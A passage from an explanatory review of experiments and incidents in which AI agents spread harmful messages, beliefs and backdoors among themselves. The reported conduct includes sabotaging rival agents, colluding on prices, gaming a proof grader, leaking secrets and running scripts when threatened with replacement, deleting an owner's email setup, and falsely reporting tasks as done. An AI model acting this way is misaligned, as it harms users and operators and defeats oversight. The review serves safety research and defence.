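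Gradual drift can also go unnoticed if each update is compared only with the previous version. Suppose a developer accepts any update that scores at most one point lower than the last version on a safety test. Twenty updates could each pass and together lower the score by 20 points. Comparing each version with a fixed original avoids this with little extra work, but it wouldn't catch a poisoned belief that the test doesn't cover. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed while the model learned the attacker's claims. The GPT-4o update also did well in OpenAI's tests before release, although some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

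After a bad update, the operator can delete a single lesson stored as text but, as Lin and colleagues note, can't undo a change to the weights as precisely. When Shao and colleagues gave further safety training to one model that had trained itself, its share of safe responses rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. Restoring old weights is more reliable, but the operator also has to remove the bad ratings from the data, or the model will learn the same lesson again in the next update.

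There is almost no public evidence about frontier models that update their weights from live use. Hillel and colleagues trained small models with simulated users, as did Kongsilp. The largest model that Shao and colleagues tested after a change to its weights had 70 billion parameters, and it had learned from model-generated tasks, not from customers. The GPT-4o case involved a frontier model and real users, but it was a single large update, not continuous learning. Cursor's Composer does learn continuously from users, but the only public account comes from the company. An outsider can't estimate how many hostile ratings it would take to change such a model without knowing how the company filters ratings, how much weight it gives them and how many honest users rate the same kind of request.

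## Experiments on spread between agents through messages and shared stores

In the experiments described so far, the damage mostly stayed with the attacked agent. But an agent that can message others, or write to a store they read, can pass the attack on. Three demonstrations showed this in 2024. In Morris II, by Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, a malicious prompt in an email compromised one user's assistant and then spread to other users. Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection passed an instruction from agent to agent and reached nearly half of a simulated society of ten agents within about five turns. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, spread an attack from a single image through a simulated group of a million agents. The larger group adds less evidence than it might seem to, because if the number of infected agents doubles each round, going from one to a million takes only 20 rounds.

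*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that these attacks used memory systems that store incoming text and images unchanged. The software copied the message, so the attacker didn't have to persuade any agent to adopt it. The paper instead studies messages that spread only if each agent accepts them and decides to pass them on.

### A belief planted in a coding team

Six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. They took tasks from a common queue, edited the same files, ran commands and sent one another messages. Each kept its own memory file. One agent had a different system prompt (the standing instructions an agent receives before it starts work), which gave it a belief and told it to spread that belief. Unlike the others, this agent could only send messages.

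The two harmless beliefs were that whales need protecting and that AI systems deserve moral consideration. The other two were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans. To find wording that spread, the researchers had another model, Kimi K2.5, write variants of each prompt. They ran each variant four times, kept the ones that spread best and repeated the process, typically for nine generations. The results therefore show how well a message spreads after being selected for spreading, but not how often such a message would arise by itself.

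At the end, each agent learned that its context was about to be wiped and got one last turn to write in its memory file. A judge model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. To earn a 3 for the belief about whales, an agent had to add arguments or projects of its own, not just repeat what it had heard. This strict test can miss agents that write little. DeepSeek V3.2 never recorded the belief about AI welfare, apparently because it was bad at using its memory file.

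With that exception, the harmless beliefs spread among agents on every model tested. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful messages better, though the models also differ in other ways. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, so an independent replication would be useful.

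Infected agents changed what they worked on. Agents that had adopted the belief about whales wrote code for interpreting whale sounds. In one run on Gemini 3 Flash, agents that had adopted the belief about AI dominance dropped their tasks and wrote manifestos into the project's files. They often discussed converting or excluding teammates who had not joined. Seriously harmful actions were rare, and agents probed the surrounding network in only 1 of 20 trials.

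The researchers also tried two topologies. In one, the original agent could message all five others. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the remaining four. Far fewer agents adopted the beliefs in the second topology, because the message usually failed at the second hop. But the researchers had selected the messages in the first topology, where the original agent could persuade every other agent directly, so a message could score well even if it was bad at getting its readers to spread it.

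### Chains of short meetings

In the second experiment, the researchers rewarded messages that could make a second hop, from the agent that received them to another agent. Agents met in pairs, with ten turns each, and kept only their files from one session to the next. One of these files was part of the system prompt and the agent could edit it, as in the open-source assistant OpenClaw. The researchers selected messages over two hops and then tested them over longer chains.

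Beliefs could now survive ten hops, but they often changed along the way. One message about the rights of AI systems no longer mentioned rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that take one another seriously. Another, about American dominance, became a remark about the agents' operating system. Messages infected new agents just as often after their content had changed, so an attacker might spread a message without spreading the intended belief. Messages that agents copied word for word kept their content much better.

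Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages that asked agents to do something rather than believe something. The four actions were leaving a cryptocurrency advertisement in a file, secretly tagging a programmer's files, deleting a user's files, and running an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. An attempt to create a message that would steal secrets failed completely on Haiku 4.5 but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

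| Model | Belief in AI dominance, coding team | Requests for an action, chain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Spread | Spread |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Did not spread | Spread |
| GPT-5.4 | Did not spread | Spread about as well as on Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Did not spread | Did not spread |

A model's resistance to one kind of message is weak evidence of its resistance to another. Agents on Haiku 4.5 rejected an openly hostile ideology but forwarded a request to delete files when the message presented it as routine cleanup.

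In a longer test, all four requests were still spreading after 20 hops. Each hop consisted of 20 meetings, divided among the agents infected at the previous hop, and the chain continued if at least one meeting succeeded. Lasting 20 hops therefore doesn't require a high infection rate. In this design, a message that infected only one agent in five would have about a 79% chance of lasting that long.

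More worryingly, for two of the four requests, some of the altered versions that survived to the end infected more agents than the original did. These improvements arose without anyone designing them, because agents made small changes as they passed the message on, and the changes that helped it spread were more likely to survive.

### How many contacts an outbreak needs

If an infected agent has a probability p of infecting each agent it meets, the message tends to spread exponentially once infected agents each meet more than 1/p others, which is equivalent to a reproduction number above one. In the chain experiment, p depended mainly on where the infected agent had saved the message. About 88% of infected agents saved it in the file that formed part of their system prompt, and they infected 55% of the agents they met. The rest saved it in other files and infected only 17%, mostly because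 they never tried to pass the message on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a message had to spread through public posts. No post that relied on persuasion alone spread beyond the first agent it infected, even when the content was harmless. The researchers had some success only when the post led agents to run a script that rewrote their instructions, a method closer to that of an ordinary computer virus.

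| How the message spread | Chance of infecting each agent reached | Agents that must be reached for R above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting, message saved in the system prompt | 55% | 2 |
| Meeting, message saved in other files | 17% | 6 |
| Post with a script, Gemini 3 Flash | about 60% | 2 |
| Post with a script, GPT-5.4 | about 5% | 21 |

These thresholds are low. They apply to the whole time an agent stays infected, so an agent that is infected for a week and meets one other agent a day exceeds both thresholds for meetings. Even the 5% in the last row would be enough on a busy network, where 21 agents could easily read the same post.

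However, the laboratory conditions favoured spread. Most of the agents had nothing else to do, started with almost empty workspaces and could talk for ten turns. When agents had coding tasks, infected ones often focused on those and failed to pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when their instructions described the conversation as part of a social network. The script results cover only one hop.

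Evidence from the real Moltbook suggests that such spread is hard to achieve. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched about 700,000 posts, after removing a large spam campaign, and found about 2,000 that seemed to be trying to start something like a mind virus. Several attempts looked successful at first because many accounts posted the same text, but in most cases a few automated accounts had written nearly all the posts, and activity soon faded when they stopped. A few agents reposted a message, but the researchers found no clear case of one agent infecting a second that then infected a third.

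### What a short warning can and cannot stop

The simplest defence that Papadopoulos and colleagues tried was one paragraph in the system prompt. It explained that some ideas are designed to spread between agents, and told the agent to refuse if anyone asked it to do something and pass the request on. With this warning, the action messages stopped spreading. The researchers then reran the selection process for 15 generations against warned agents on Haiku 4.5, and none of the more than 150 messages they tested got past one hop. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to remove the message from their files. If enough agents have the warning, it also protects those that don't, because outbreaks tend to die out before reaching them.

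Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, partly because the warning worked and partly because attacks take effort, since a message made for one model or setting often fails in another. Attackers also seldom need a message that spreads between agents. In many coding systems, all the agents share a computer, so compromising one agent already gives access to the machine. On a social network, an attacker can post the same text from many accounts. Harmful messages also have to overcome a model's safety training, so developers' work against other attacks helps against them too.

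The researchers expect some of this to change. A company might give one agent permission to make payments and let it communicate with only a few other agents. An outside attacker would then need a message that could travel through those agents to reach it. Once an outbreak had reached many agents, it would be hard to end, because the operator would have to reset most of them at once to stop the others from reinfecting them.

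The warning has several limitations. The model used in the selection process nearly always wrote open requests to pass something on, which are what the warning describes. A human attacker, or one who combined the message with a technique for bypassing safety training, might do better. A warning also can't help when software does the copying, as in the attacks of 2024, or when a script rewrites the agent's instructions. It may also block legitimate messages, since "update this library and tell the others" is a normal request in a software team.

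Filtering for suspicious vocabulary would work no better. Many of the successful messages contained similar language about consciousness, persistence and resonance, but this largely reflected the writing style of the model that produced them. Some messages without these themes spread just as well.

### Bias that spreads without an open request

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether an agent can influence others without mentioning the subject of the influence. They used odd associations inside language models. For example, a model told to favour a particular three-digit number may, for no apparent reason, also become more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. The researchers tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers to find those with the strongest effect on the model's preference for each of ten animals.

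The researchers then arranged six agents in a chain, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They instructed the first agent to favour one of these numbers and to share its enthusiasm. Each agent talked only to its neighbours, and the researchers discarded the few conversations that mentioned the animal. Afterwards, they asked every agent for its favourite animal.

Talking about random numbers also changed the agents' answers, so the selected numbers need to be compared with that control. Compared with random numbers, the selected ones made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the lion, the third about 5 times as likely and the sixth about twice as likely. At the sixth agent, the difference was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. Influence that fades like this is unlikely to cause an outbreak, but it might still matter if many agents talk directly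 to the first one.

A preference for lions is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for numbers that made agents more or less truthful. They gave three agents in a chain 684 questions about common misconceptions. The third agent's accuracy was 1.3 percentage points higher with the most helpful number than with the most harmful one, a difference of about nine questions. The average difference between the helpful and harmful numbers was 0.4 points, or about three questions. Discussing any number at all reduced accuracy more than the choice of number did. The model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly without a conversation, but no agent exceeded 74.6% after one.

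The experiment shows that a filter looking for the harmful subject could miss this kind of influence. The messages were not entirely innocuous, though, since a person reading them would see agents expressing enthusiasm for a number. The associations differ between models, so a group that mixes several models should be harder to influence this way than a group of copies.

Bias can also spread through ordinary discussion. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a panel of agents assessed job applicants over several rounds. The researchers gave one agent an ethnic bias for two rounds, then removed the instruction that caused it. By then the bias had spread to the rest of the panel, where it persisted. The paper says that a brief disturbance can "permanently" shift a panel's behaviour, but a limited number of rounds can't establish permanence. Still, the result suggests that correcting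 the agent at fault may not be enough, because the other agents can keep the bias going.

### What protection costs in cooperation

Agents that distrust one another's messages are harder to infect but may cooperate less well. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent managed the project and another controlled the laboratory robot. After work began, an attacker sent one of the others a message intended to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode.

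The attacker succeeded only if the harmful instruction reached an agent that would carry it out. This measure is useful for organisations where only a few agents have dangerous permissions, because the number of agents infected on the way doesn't matter. Agents usually reworded the message instead of copying it. Without defences, the laboratory exploded in about 23% of runs.

Peigné and colleagues compared two kinds of defence. The first was an instruction to beware of suspicious messages, which in one version also asked agents to work against the spread of such messages. The second, which they called a vaccine, was a false memory of receiving an unrelated malicious request and refusing it. In one version, the agent also remembered warning other agents. To measure cooperation, the researchers sent agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many they accepted. The figures are averages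 over five OpenAI models from 2024.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to beware | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to beware and resist | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Memory of refusing and warning others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The instructions made agents much less cooperative, while the false memories did not measurably reduce cooperation. The difference was largest for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Its agents never caused an explosion when instructed to beware and resist, but they accepted only 17% of the harmless requests, down from 92%. Agents given the false memory of refusing also never caused an explosion, and they still accepted 92%.

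*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes this "security tax" as an observed trade-off in which stronger controls reduce harmful behaviour but make agents worse at working together. The figures for false memories suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. One explanation is that an example shows an agent what an attack looks like, whereas an agent given a general instruction has to guess, and guesses too cautiously. The warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues used is an instruction, but it describes a specific pattern, so its effect on cooperation could fall anywhere between that of an example and that of a general instruction.

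These results have limits. Each model went through only 36 runs per defence. False memories didn't work for every model, and GPT-4o-mini caused an explosion in half of its runs with the memory of refusing, the same as with no defence. The attacks were simple and the models are now old. Accepting an odd request is only part of cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues didn't measure whether the laboratory still got its research done.

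### Stores that many agents read

Agents can share a store such as a common memory or a message board like the one OpenAI's agents used in July 2026. An agent that spreads a message has to reach and persuade each new target, but a single entry in a shared store exposes every agent that later reads it. The writer and reader don't need to know about each other or be active at the same time, so the entry can reach agents that start work after the operator has shut down the one that wrote it.

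Even a weak message in a shared store can do damage if enough agents read it. Warning most of the agents also doesn't protect the rest, because an unwarned agent reads the message directly from the store, however many others have ignored it. When a message spreads through meetings between agents instead, each agent that refuses it breaks a chain of transmission.

The risk also depends on how agents read the store. In the chain experiment, a message had a much larger effect when it was in the system prompt than when the agent had to come across it among its files. This suggests that operators should be most careful with shared text that every agent loads at the start of a session. If agents search a store only when they need something, fewer of them see each entry. But this doesn't remove the danger, because an attacker can word entries so that agents retrieve them for many different tasks,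 as Yang and colleagues found.

Operators can keep track of which agent wrote what. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* describes BlockA2A, which verifies each agent's identity and keeps tamper-resistant logs so that operators can hold an agent accountable and withdraw its access. Such logs help after someone has noticed a problem, but they don't reveal that a trusted agent has written something false, possibly because it was itself deceived. According to the survey, nobody has found a way to enforce security in large groups without either assuming that agents are trustworthy or tightly controlling their messages.

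### Public skill libraries

A public skill library is a shared store whose writers and readers are mostly strangers. On the marketplace described in *From Anatomy to Smells*, an attacker who took over an average publisher's account could change about 15 skills at once. Anyone who then installed one of those skills would get the altered version without an infected agent having to pass it on.

For an attacker, skills also have an advantage over messages. An agent has reason to be wary when a stranger asks it to change its instructions, but users install skills to give an agent new instructions and code. In ClawWorm, a 2026 study of OpenClaw agents that Papadopoulos and colleagues discuss, the attack spread through both conversations in messaging apps and malicious skills. It took hold as soon as an agent ran contaminated installation instructions.

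Moltbook has a real example of a public package that changed agents in this way, though it did not spread far. Posts promoting Crustafarianism, a religion for agents, included an installation command that replaced an agent's instructions and memory with text about the religion. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that one account had written most of the posts about the religion, and that fewer than ten of the posts containing the command came from other agents. The command could therefore change an agent's instructions without making the agent spread it. The posts don't reveal how many agents ran the command without mentioning it, so more agents could have been affected.

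A poisoned skill can compromise every agent that installs it even if none of them passes it on, so R is a poor measure of this risk. The number of installations and the time it takes to remove the skill from every agent are better measures.

### Training pooled from many participants

Weights can also be a shared store when many learners send their updates to a server that combines them into one model. This is called *federated learning* when the learners are separate devices that keep their own data. A participant can try to plant a *backdoor* in the shared model, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. If this works, the other participants receive the backdoor with the next version of the model, without communicating with the attacker.

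Limiting the size of updates or using a trimmed mean makes an attack harder. But few honest participants will have data containing a rare trigger, so their updates do little to counteract the backdoor. An attacker who takes part in many rounds can also build up the backdoor gradually. Testing the combined model on ordinary inputs won't reveal it, because the model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger. The server can't inspect the data behind each update either, since keeping that data private is usually the reason for training this way.

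Developers can instead pool the text their agents produce and train one model on it. They can then read the training data, but reading it may not be enough. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased text on other subjects. The researchers strictly filtered the paraphrases to make sure they kept the original meaning, then trained another copy of the model on them. That copy became more likely to prefer the same animal.

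The effect was about as large when the text contradicted the preference as when the text was unrelated to it. For dolphins, the preference rose by 18.1 percentage points with contradictory text and 19.1 with unrelated text. For eagles, the increases were 12.8 and 11.1 points. Something in the model's phrasing apparently carried the preference, regardless of content.

The paper uses a preference for dolphins as a convenient test case and doesn't show that a harmful goal would pass between models as easily. The evidence is also limited to pairs of the same model, with mixed results when the two models differ. This still covers a company that runs many copies of one model and trains the next version on their combined output. The paper suggests recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. For a company whose agents keep learning,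 this means testing the agents that supply the data as well as the data itself.

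## Experiments on how agents behave in groups

A group of agents can fail even when no infection, poisoned entry or hidden bias passes between its members. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, 2025) sorts such failures by the agents' incentives. In *miscoordination*, agents with compatible goals interfere with one another. In *conflict*, the agents' goals clash. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people need them to compete or check one another.

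Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers all three. The company's researchers placed groups of Claude agents, usually all running on the same model, in shared coding projects, markets and discussions. Most experiments had no attacker.

### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model often approach the same job in similar ways, whereas people tend to approach it differently. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once and asked them to build a game together, 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". When agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, several in different runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, agents had to make something impressive, and over half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws pictures by simulating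 light). These agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents choosing the same branch name is a nuisance at most, but similar behavior does more harm when agents compete for a scarce resource. Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job. At 30 requests a second each, ten agents would send that many requests in a little over two hours. The result resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone overwhelms a system with requests, but nobody intended one.

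Anthropic attributes the flood of requests to the agents' similarity. The queue may be as much of a cause, since any agent can gain by asking more often than the others. Testing a group of different models on the same queue would help separate the two explanations. Anthropic also picked these examples from a larger set of experiments, so 18 out of 30 isn't a typical rate of agreement. It expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude.

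Even so, sameness helps an attacker with access to the same model, who can rehearse an attack in private and expect many members of the group to respond alike. Adding more copies then does little to protect the group, as in the calculation for reviewers with a shared blind spot.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

In the conflict test, three agents had four hours to move a program on a shared server from Python to another language. Anthropic gave each agent a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and didn't tell it about the other two.

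With every model tested, the agents soon treated each other's changes as deliberate interference and began to sabotage one another. They disabled other agents' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down competing work, and planted code disguised as another agent's. Each agent was carrying out a legitimate instruction, so there was no injected prompt for a filter to detect.

Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model and sorted them by how they ended. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, in which all three agents agreed to a resolution. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or never reached a settlement. In some other episodes, all but one of the agents gave up.

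Agents can do damage before they reach a truce. Those running on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 often locked the others out first and made peace afterwards. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to find which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers then abandoned the job their user had given them. In many other truces, agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. An operator would want them to ask for that help at the start of the conflict.

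Anthropic designed the test after seeing similar behaviour in real use, though it doesn't report how common that behaviour is. The setup made conflict easy because the agents had enough authority over the server to revoke one another's access. If only one agent could deploy changes, the other two would have to wait or ask for help.

### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic tested collusion with a Bertrand game, a standard economic model in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Three to eight agents bought the product at the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public listings board to match one another's prices to the penny.

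A public board can be enough to keep prices high because it lets sellers respond quickly to a price cut. Suppose five sellers buy at 10, sell at 15 and share 100 customers equally. Each earns 20 × 5 = 100 per round. A seller who drops to 14 takes all the customers and earns 400 per round until the others match the new price, after which each earns 80. If the others can match within the same round, a seller would never earn the 400 and so has no reason to cut its price.

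Matching prices alone don't prove collusion, though, because fierce competition would also bring every seller to the same price, just above 10. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but doesn't report how far above the wholesale price the matched prices stayed. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence.

The same problem could affect groups in which some agents check the work of others. An operator might block messages between a worker and its reviewer, but the two would still see each other's output in the shared project. The pricing game suggests that this could be enough for them to collude, though none of the agents in that experiment reviewed another's work.

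### Whom agents believe

An agent in a group has to judge whether to believe what the others report. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scripted "scouts", one of which lied at a fixed rate. The scouts' reports overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

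As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models' decisions fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Newer models generally came closer to the result of a policy that ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. A real attacker would be harder to catch than this scout, because they could choose when to lie and tell the truth until an important decision.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same three facts in favour of Smith, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Jones. If they pool everything, Jones wins by four facts to three, but if they discuss only what they all know, they choose Smith. Psychologists call this kind of problem a *hidden profile*. For each model, Anthropic gave groups of four agents 400 of these problems, on subjects such as hiring, investment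 and buying property.

| Who decided | Share of correct choices |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Near 100% |
| Four agents on Mythos 5 | About 85% |
| Four agents on any other model tested | 17–36% |

Groups on every model except Mythos 5 scored below the 50% expected from chance. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the low scores reflect groups that failed to share or use information, rather than models that couldn't reason about it. Anthropic notes that the same thing happens among people, who either fail to mention what only they know or don't press it once the others seem to agree. These two causes need different remedies, but the share of correct votes doesn't distinguish between them.

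Debate is therefore an imperfect defence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, having several agents debate a poisoned lesson made the attack less successful. But if only one agent has seen the evidence that a supplier's new bank account is false, it has to raise that evidence and persuade the others. Making all the agents more trusting would make them more likely to listen to it, but also more likely to believe a liar. Anthropic argues that human institutions avoid this problem by making trust conditional. A court, for example, discounts testimony from people with something to gain but still hears a lone witness.

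### Pressure from a crowd

Agents may also give in to a group's demands when the group has something they need. The technology company AE Studio tested this at an internal hackathon, and the results became public in November 2026. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, a coding agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while keeping an access token secret. A forum of 24 other agents had the solution but demanded that the coding agent first post the token and run a setup script.

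In 181 trials, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. With an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%. When the researchers told agents that this was their last attempt and that they would be replaced if they failed, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% without the threat.

The difference between the forums may not come from the size of the crowd. The 24 agents also withheld the answer until they got the token, so an agent may have handed it over in exchange for help instead of following the majority. A single stranger making the same demand would be a better control. There is some evidence of peer influence elsewhere. Anderson reports that agents in the Hugging Face attack reasoned that they should continue because their peers had already begun.

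The 15% is an average over very different models. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists nine, and most of the leaked tokens came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request in 50 trials, which makes a true failure rate above about 6% unlikely. The providers' content filters cut short the trials of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, so neither has a full score.

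In 49 further runs, the researchers didn't mention the forum, but 80% of the agents found and opened it anyway. Three agents posted the token and five ran the script.

Few agents told their users what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 that gave away the token, only 8 volunteered this, but all 43 admitted it when asked. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 volunteered this and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are larger than 15% and 24% of 181 trials, so they probably include other runs. The results suggest that asking an agent directly whether it shared secrets or ran outside code is a simple precaution, though it may work less well if an attacker has told the agent to lie.

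Larger simulations also suggest that testing an agent alone can miss leaks. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran thousands of agents for a simulated month on a platform modelled on Moltbook. The agents committed more privacy violations in longer social exchanges than in single exchanges.

### Cheating and resistance in a swarm of 100

Agents in a swarm can discover a harmful method on their own and teach it to each other. In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of 100 agents working on unsolved mathematical conjectures. The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?* (2026) reports that the agents had a message board, direct messages and a shared knowledge library. The agents were not supposed to fool the program that graded their proofs.

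Within an hour, some agents had found a way to do so. One method was to turn a conjecture into a trivially true statement, which the agent could then "prove". The agents shared the exploit, which no outsider had planted, through the library and messages, and it spread as fewer unsolved conjectures remained.

Other agents began to oppose the cheating, also without human prompting. They checked suspect proofs, warned their peers, organised boycotts, filed complaints and proposed fixes to the grader. Import AI (2026) adds that they lacked the tools to stop the cheating. Operators could address this, for example by letting an agent's complaint suspend a disputed proof until a person has looked at it. But an attacker could then use false complaints to block honest work.

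The DeepMind researchers recommend giving agents attractive channels that people can monitor, because agents without legitimate channels may set up hidden ones. A case study of one swarm can't show what the same agents would have done without their message board. Anthropic's experiments support the advice indirectly. Removing the sellers' channels didn't stop them from matching prices, and the agents that flooded the job queue had no other way to coordinate. However, a channel that every agent reads can also spread an exploit quickly, as the message board did in the case study.

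### Two weeks with agents that remember

Most of these experiments lasted hours and used agents with little history. But in *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran a two-week test in February 2026 on six agents with lasting memory, email accounts and access to Discord, a group messaging service. The agents ran on OpenClaw and could run commands and rewrite their own operating instructions. Four used Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty researchers talked to them and tried to make them fail.

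The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and passed unsafe practices on to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't.

In one case, a researcher asked an agent she didn't own to keep a fictional password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its email setup after she approved a more drastic option. This damaged its owner's property for the sake of a stranger's secret, because the agent lost access to the owner's mail without reliably checking that the secret was gone.

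Shapira and colleagues aimed to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate how often. They also did not follow OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. They gave the agents unrestricted power to run commands, in some cases with administrator rights. A careful operator would have prevented some of the breaches.

The study is weaker evidence about groups than its setting suggests, because the six agents were split between two servers and people started most of their actions. The agents rarely used the scheduling tools that would have let them work unprompted. A simple instruction to check email took days to refine because an agent at first kept answering the same messages. The experiment does show that memory, several users and contact between agents can together cause trouble within two weeks, but not how much each contributes, because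 Shapira and colleagues didn't run the same agents without memory or without one another.

### Whether a swarm finds more than separate agents

Agents that cooperate well could also make an attacker more capable. Anthropic measured this by having agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In the swarm, 45 agents shared a forum, reviewed one another's findings and could search anywhere in the projects. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. For comparison, independent agents each searched an assigned part of the projects' core code. The table shows the results for Mythos Preview. The figures for core code are calculated from Anthropic's estimate that about half of the swarm's findings were outside the core code.

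| | Independent agents | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used | 6.5 million | 27 million |
| Vulnerabilities found | 21 | 266 |
| Found per million tokens | 3.2 | 9.9 |
| Found in core code per million tokens | 3.2 | About 5 |

The swarm found nearly 13 times as many vulnerabilities but used four times as many tokens. The independent agents had been told to concentrate on the core code, and about half of the swarm's findings were outside it. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable per token within the core code. The remaining gap in the table is too small to mean much when one method has only 21 findings.

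Anthropic also calls the methods complementary, because they had only 12 findings in common. However, the swarm found 254 vulnerabilities that the independent agents missed, while the independent agents found only 9 that the swarm missed.

The experiment changed whether agents could communicate, where they could search and how long they ran, so it can't show how much communication helped. A fairer test would give 45 agents that can't communicate the same freedom to choose where to search and the same number of tokens. Agents in the swarm built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which might help more in a longer search. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a swarm running on Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

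Searching for flaws is also unusually easy to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic tested a task whose parts depend more on each other, asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. The games were slow and confusing. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference.

In runs with 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high acceptance rate while also doing substantial work on shared files. An attacker might therefore gain much more from a swarm when the work splits into separate searches than when it requires a long plan whose steps depend closely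 on each other.

### Results that change with the model

Measurements of group behaviour can go out of date within months. Below are Anthropic's results from the two experiments in which its models differed most visibly.

| Model | Shared game project | Incompatible instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few changes accepted | Mostly ended by force or never settled |
| Opus 4.8 | Most accepted, little shared code | Mostly settled within two hours |
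| Mythos Preview | Most accepted, little shared code | Mostly settled within two hours, sometimes after a lockout |
| Sonnet 5 | Most accepted, more shared code | No result reported |
| Mythos 5 | Not tested | Truce in 98% of episodes |

The newer models did better, but greater ability doesn't reliably make a group safer. Agents running on the Mythos models could lock out their rivals more quickly, and Anthropic concludes that more capable agents aren't necessarily better coordinated. Publishing so many unflattering results gives the company some credibility, but it tested only its own models. Other laboratories' models may fail in different ways, and groups that mix models remain largely untested.

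Developers have also begun to train agents for group work. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now trains its models partly alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to pursue goals together. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, described this training in interviews after the company announced that 10,000 agents had worked together on a famous mathematical problem. Experiments on models without such training may underestimate both how well a swarm can work and how readily its members follow one another.

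Understanding AI also raises the question of whether training agents to cooperate with their peers could make it easier for strangers to turn them against their users. GPT-6.1-Sol's refusals in the AE Studio test are mildly reassuring, but the test didn't compare versions of that model with and without group training. That comparison requires access to both versions, which usually only the developer has.

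## Recorded attacks by coordinated agents

Unlike experiments, real incidents lack a control group, but they show what agents do when nobody planned for them to meet. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to attack the company or to work together.

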